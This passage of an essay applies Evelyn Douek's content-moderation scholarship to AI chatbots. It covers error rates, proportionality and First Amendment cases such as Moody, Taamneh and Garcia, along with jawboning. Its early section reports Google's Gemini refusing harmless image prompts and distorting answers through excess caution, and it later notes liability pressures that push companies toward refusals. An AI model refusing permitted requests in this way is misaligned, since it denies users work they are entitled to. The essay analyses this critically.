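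An average error rate can also hide who is harmed by the mistakes. VentureBeat mentions a reported 2019 finding by Meta's engineers that an Instagram moderation algorithm was 50% more likely to ban Black users than white users. A company could publish a very low overall error rate for such a system.

Google's Gemini failed more publicly. In February 2024 Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people, after users showed it producing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and declining some requests for pictures of white people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range made no sense, and that the model had become much more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Douek and Stamos discussed the incident in Stanford Law School's *News Update 3/11*, an episode whose summary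 calls it a "public relations crisis".

The refusals were ordinary false positives. The soldiers are harder to classify, because Gemini blocked nothing and the pictures broke no obvious rule. The model answered badly as a side effect of Google's attempt to prevent a different fault. The podcast also covered a similar failure at Instagram, which apologised in October 2023 for inserting the word "terrorist" into translations of Palestinian users' profiles. Douek's two kinds of error describe decisions about whether to allow speech. A company whose software writes the speech also has to measure how often its precautions distort the answer, and a count of refusals will not include those cases.

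### When the harm is rare and grave

Averages are least useful for the harms people fear most. Suppose 1,000 of the million bad requests in the example are for help with suicide or with building a weapon. The 50,000 bad requests that the strict filter misses could include all of these, and it would still catch 95% overall. A critic could fairly say that judging the system by its overall performance overlooks the only failures that matter.

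Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, a person who tried 14 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may have a higher chance.

Douek anticipates part of this objection. "Accepting errors does not mean accepting all errors," she writes, and some errors may do so much harm that a company should not offer the product at all. She suggests that live video may be an example, because broadcasts of violence are very harmful and moderators struggle to catch them in time. For AI, this would mean that a company should withhold an ability from a model, or from most of its users, if it can't control that ability well enough.

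Douek also doesn't let companies dismiss a grave failure as one of the inevitable few. In 2020 Facebook left up a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg described this as an "operational mistake". Users had reported the militia's event 455 times, about two thirds of all the reports about events that day. The figure showed that Facebook's reporting system had failed, which nobody could have seen from the page alone. The same reasoning supports separate error rates for suicide and weapons, because a good average can hide a bad result in either.

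A company can also apply proportionality to each subject. In Douek's version, the company must state the restriction publicly in advance and explain its purpose. It must then show that the restriction serves that purpose, that nothing milder would work, and that the benefit justifies the harm to speech. The purpose of a rule against giving information about suicide methods is easy to defend, but a complete refusal to talk about suicide would probably fail the test of necessity, because the model could withhold the method, keep talking and suggest a crisis line. It could also discuss suicide freely with someone who is writing about prevention or grieving for a friend. Chatbots have more of these intermediate options than social networks do, because they can write a different answer for each person.

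Strict enforcement still harms some people, even when it targets grave content. In December 2023 the podcast's show notes, in My Podcast Data, pointed to people who had suddenly lost their entire Google accounts because of the company's risk-averse approach to child abuse material and its poor customer service. Douek argues that people will accept mistakes more readily if a company reliably corrects them. Google could have restored a wrongly closed account, so a strict filter with a quick appeal might have been a fair compromise. That compromise doesn't work for harmful answers that get through, because a company can't undo the harm once an answer has helped someone to die.

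That asymmetry favours caution, but it doesn't determine how much is warranted. Douek concedes that proportionality cannot determine how much weight each interest deserves. She quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that balancing unlike interests is like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, and adds that platforms have to do it with only a hammer and a blindfold. She replies that companies already make these comparisons, so they should make them openly enough for others to dispute. She also warns that punishing platforms for individual errors will lead them to remove too much, because they gain very little from any one post. An AI company that fears being sued over a single conversation has a similar reason to refuse requests.

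For suicide, researchers could at least study whether a kind of answer helps or harms people. The effects of answers about weapons capable of killing thousands are much harder to study, because attacks with them are so rare that there is almost no record to learn from. If answering one dangerous request might lead to a massacre, a company could justify refusing nearly any number of chemistry students, unless it had some estimate of how likely an attack was to depend on its answer. Douek's method requires that estimate, but she offers no way to make one.

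## Whether the First Amendment limits regulation of AI outputs

An AI company decides how many harmless requests to refuse in order to stop a harmful one. If a legislature tries to make that decision instead, or a court considers holding the company liable for a bad decision, the company will probably argue that the First Amendment protects its model's outputs. The strength of that argument depends on whether an output counts as speech, whose right is at stake if it does (the company's, or the user's right to speak or read), and which regulations the government could still justify.

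Douek has dealt with these questions mainly in her work on social media, often with Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago.

### Why Section 230 may not help

Social networks seldom need a First Amendment defence when someone sues them over a user's post, because Section 230, a 1996 statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider, so a user who libels a neighbour on Facebook is the provider of the libel. But if a chatbot invents a criminal record for the neighbour in reply to an innocent question, the company looks at least partly responsible for the words because its model generated them.

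The company could answer that its model only rearranges what other people have written. That is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less plausible when it makes something up. At oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text an AI composes. But the Supreme Court declined to rule on the statute in that case, as Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh* explains. AI companies therefore have more reason than social networks to rely on the First Amendment.

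### Whether an output is speech, and whose

Character Technologies tried this in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the trial judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The case later settled. The ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial judge who had not yet heard any evidence, and it rested on the inadequacy of one company's argument.

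Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make a better argument for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They think the company that built a model may have First Amendment rights in its output, but they put more weight on the rights of users, who use the model to write and to learn. They don't claim that the software itself has rights. The Supreme Court protected readers in 1965, when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights even though the foreign governments that sent it did not. Similarly, a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would restrict what their users could read and write, even if the software has no rights.

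Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). On this view, speech needs somebody who means to say something. The company doesn't know that a particular conversation is happening and can't predict what its model will write, while the user asks the question without composing the answer. This is a serious problem for a company that claims the outputs as its own speech. Nearly all the usage policies that Gao and colleagues studied also disclaim responsibility for outputs, which will make it awkward for those companies to tell a judge that the outputs are their speech.

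The argument is weaker against readers' claims, because their right in the 1965 case did not depend on the sender having rights. A chatbot's account of a war or an election is much more like a pamphlet than a thermometer reading, which also informs people but which nobody thinks the First Amendment protects.

Which regulations are suspect depends on whose First Amendment right a court recognises. If the right belongs to the company, almost any rule about outputs interferes with it. If it belongs to readers, a law that keeps information from them is still suspect, but a law requiring the company to tell them when they are talking to a machine might serve that right.

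### Moody and the right to edit

The Supreme Court came closest to these questions in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Florida barred large platforms from removing or demoting news organisations and posts by or about political candidates, and Texas barred them from discriminating among posts by viewpoint. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that moderation was censorship and not protected speech. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had worked out how the laws would apply to services such as Gmail or Uber.

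Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless left little doubt that a company exercises editorial discretion when it selects and arranges other people's posts in Facebook's news feed or on YouTube's home page. Editorial discretion is a publisher's First Amendment right to choose what speech it carries and how. The government may not override those choices to balance the debate.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but wondered how far this extends to automated decisions. If people decide to remove a certain kind of post and write software to find it, the software carries out their choice. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has still made an expressive choice if people tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what that means. She left the question open.

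Her distinction could produce odd results for AI companies. People chose Midjourney's rule against drawing Xi Jinping, so the rule has a good claim to protection, even though Douek ridiculed the reason for it. A company that left such decisions to its model might have a weaker claim, even if the decisions were sensible.

Douek and Lakier discussed the ruling on the day it came out, in Moderated Content's *The Supreme Court's Netchoice Ruling* (2024). Douek was relieved that the Court rejected both sides' extreme positions. At the hearing, Justice Samuel Alito had asked the platforms' lawyer whether Gmail could delete the accounts of Tucker Carlson or Rachel Maddow because of their views, and the lawyer said it might be able to. Douek called this "a very aggressive argument". She liked the majority's insistence that courts look at what each part of each service does.

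She also saw circularity in the reasoning. Because a news feed seems to express something and an inbox does not, a state could apparently forbid Gmail from discriminating by viewpoint. But if Gmail began to discriminate, it could claim to be expressing a message, and the law meant to stop it would no longer apply.

Lakier thought the majority's principles led to this result. The Court relied on an earlier case about Boston's St Patrick's Day parade, whose organisers had won the right to exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The organisers had almost never excluded anyone before and had not explained what message the parade was meant to convey. If they could claim editorial discretion, Lakier saw little to stop Etsy or a dog-walking app from claiming it too. She suggested that the Court could have distinguished speech to a broad public from messages to one person, or treated email as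 a common carrier, a business such as a telephone company that must serve everyone.

They did not discuss chatbots, and these distinctions fit chatbots only partly. A chatbot's reply goes to one person in private, as an email does, but Gmail does not write the emails it delivers. AI companies also publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, which would help them claim that they have a message.

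Douek and Lakier both compared the decision with Citizens United, the 2010 ruling that let corporations spend freely on elections. Lakier complained that the Court had again protected large companies while paying little attention to others whose speech was at stake, here the platforms' users. Douek was struck that Kagan, who had argued Citizens United for the government and lost, now wholeheartedly embraced the principle that the government may not restrict some speakers to strengthen others.

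Later in 2024 the Harvard Law Review published their article "Lochner.com?". The title refers to Lochner v. New York, a 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours and has become shorthand for judges using constitutional rights to block ordinary economic regulation. Volokh responded in the same journal with an essay that he also posted in parts on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025). He agreed with much of the article but was more interested in what the recent cases permit than in criticising them. He pointed out that Moody had rejected the idea that owners have a categorical First Amendment right to control their property. Kagan had cited two older cases in which the government could make owners admit speakers, one about a shopping mall and the other about military recruiters at law schools. Lakier worried that Kagan said too little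 about these cases for lower courts to know when they apply.

Goldman's *"Speech Nirvanas" on the Internet* calls the Florida and Texas statutes "social media censorship laws", and Douek described their application to the main feeds as blatantly unconstitutional. Lakier would have been willing to strike them down entirely, as retaliation against technology companies whose politics the lawmakers disliked. A ruling on that ground would have left more room for laws with better motives. The majority's test requires the government's purpose to be unrelated to suppressing expression, and Lakier doubted that a law to protect teenagers' mental health could meet that test if it worked by limiting what they read.

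A law against chatbots encouraging self-harm would face the same difficulty, because it also targets the effect of words on a reader. But courts have not settled how the test applies even to social media. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) reported that lower courts were still struggling after *Moody*, and described a proposal by Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein to replace the editorial discretion framework.

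### How liability can suppress lawful speech

A government can change what a company allows without banning anything, by letting people sue the company over the resulting harm. Douek and Lakier wrote about this danger in *The Amendment the Court Forgot in Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh*, who had no evidence that the attacker had a Twitter account, argued that Twitter had helped the Islamic State carry out a 2017 attack in Turkey because it knew the group used its service and did too little to remove it.

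The justices compared Twitter to a bank, a gun dealer and a restaurant that serves gangsters, and nobody at the hearing said the word "speech". Douek and Lakier thought these comparisons missed the main difference, which is that Twitter deals in speech, so the threat of liability would lead it to remove lawful posts as a precaution. They gave examples from a time when the law was only uncertain: Instagram removed hashtags about the Al-Aqsa Mosque after its system confused the name with a terrorist organisation's, and YouTube removed tens of thousands of hours of video documenting war crimes in Syria. They admitted that such mistakes can have many causes, but thought legal risk was surely one.

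They also doubted that the First Amendment could repair the damage later. A user probably won't know that a platform removed their post for fear of a lawsuit, and the platform has little incentive to go to court on the user's behalf. They were alarmed when Twitter's lawyer conceded that Twitter could be liable if the Istanbul police reported ten accounts that seemed to be involved in planning an attack and Twitter left them up. At the time, the Turkish government was bringing terrorism charges against journalists.

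The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the platforms that May, and Brookings notes that other suits seeking to hold platforms liable for failing to remove speech have continued. The essay's reasoning partly applies to chatbots. An AI company has a similar reason for caution, and someone who receives an evasive reply about suicide or terrorism is unlikely to learn that a lawyer was responsible for it. But the connection between speech and harm may be much closer with chatbots. Garcia complained about her own son's conversations with the product, whereas the Taamneh plaintiffs could not connect the attacker to Twitter at all. The essay therefore supports a narrow liability rule more than it supports immunity. Such a rule might require a close link between a particular conversation and a particular injury.

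### What could survive

Even if AI outputs are speech, the government can still regulate some of them. The table applies general First Amendment doctrine to AI, and only the doubt about watermarks comes from Douek.

| Kind of rule | Example | Prospects if outputs are speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on speech the First Amendment does not protect | Fraud, or sexual abuse images of real children | Good, if the ban stays within the unprotected category |
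| Ban on a viewpoint | Forbidding chatbots to criticise officials | Almost none |
| Duty to disclose facts about a service | Reporting how often a filter makes mistakes | Fairly good, unless the duty burdens editorial discretion too much |
| Duty on everyone to mark AI content | Compulsory watermarks | Doubtful |
| Liability for injury | Damages for encouraging a user's suicide | Unsettled |

Even the best-known category of unprotected speech has unclear boundaries. Riana Pfefferkorn of the Stanford Internet Observatory was also a guest on the February 2024 episode about computer-generated child sexual abuse material. According to My Podcast Data, the episode covered her paper setting out the legal framework. The Supreme Court excludes sexual images of real children from protection because making them involves abuse. In 2002 it held that wholly virtual images, which involve no real child,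 are protected unless they are legally obscene. Several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect images made by altering a picture of an identifiable child. A generative model can produce all of these, so a prosecutor may have to establish whether a realistic picture shows a real child. An AI company can ban all such images without making that distinction, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

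Douek's remark about watermarks is her most direct known comment on AI law. In October 2023, hours before President Biden signed an executive order on AI, she and Stamos discussed it in Moderated Content's *MC Weekly Update 10/30*. Stamos praised it as a thoughtful framework that dealt with practical risks. Douek was more interested in its limits. She explained that it concentrated on national security because executive power is strongest there, and that much of the rest depended on Congress. The order told the Department of Commerce to write guidance on watermarking AI content, and told federal agencies to use the tools on their own communications. Requiring everyone to do so, she said, would be well beyond the president's power and "would run into all sorts of First Amendment problems". She did not say which. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

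Douek was more hopeful about disclosure by companies. In Moody, the Court suggested courts should judge the Florida and Texas disclosure rules by a relaxed standard, which it first used for factual statements in advertising. Douek said people like her, who generally want more transparency from platforms, could "remain happy", although the Court had doubts about making platforms explain every moderation decision to the user concerned. Lakier added that a disclosure rule still must not unduly burden editorial discretion, so the Court's broad view of that discretion could undermine its tolerance of disclosure rules.

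These two positions are compatible because a person who has to label a satirical picture must change their own expression, while a company that reports its error rates is describing its service. Douek has wanted similar reports from platforms since her Harvard article.

### Pressure without a law

Officials who can't pass a speech law can turn to jawboning, which is informal government pressure, such as threats, on a private company to change what speech it allows. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, includes AI-generated speech among the government's possible targets. He considers jawboning more nefarious than legislation, which is at least public and can be promptly challenged in court.

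Douek explained the rule against jawboning in *Federal Funding as a Jawbone* (Knight First Amendment Institute, June 2025), which discusses the Trump administration's threats to universities' funding and does not mention AI. She relied on National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), in which a New York official had allegedly used her power over financial firms to make them drop the NRA. The official was entitled to enforce insurance law against the firms, some of which had admitted breaking it, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that she could not use that power to punish the NRA's advocacy. Douek concluded that if the government's purpose is to suppress speech, it sometimes may not do informally what it could lawfully do formally.

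Government purchasing of AI is a difficult case for this rule. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Douek's essay accepts that the government may define what it spends its money on, and an agency can surely insist on an accurate model for its own staff. The constitutional objection is stronger if officials use contracts to change what a company's model tells the public. The order could have that effect without any threat, because a company may not want to train a separate model for the government. A court would then have to decide what the order's purpose was.

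In a more open dispute, Anthropic refused to drop its usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The department could have bought a different model. On Douek's account of Vullo, its lawful power over its own purchases would not excuse using that power to punish speech, though no known source records her view of the case.

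The case is unusual because the company fought. Douek's main worry about the rule against jawboning is that the government's targets often prefer to give in. A university can sue to keep its current grants, but it has no right to future ones and may not want to anger the agency that awards them. Lakier (2026) has a similar concern about Vullo, arguing that it will protect public debate only if courts and other institutions make its principles meaningful.

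AI companies that sell to the government have the same reason to comply quietly, and their users would find it hard to challenge the result. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court suggested that people who say government pressure led a company to suppress their speech may struggle to bring a case if the company could have acted on its own judgment. Douek wants courts to be sceptical when a company under pressure says it acted on principle. But a chatbot's users may not even know that its answers have changed.
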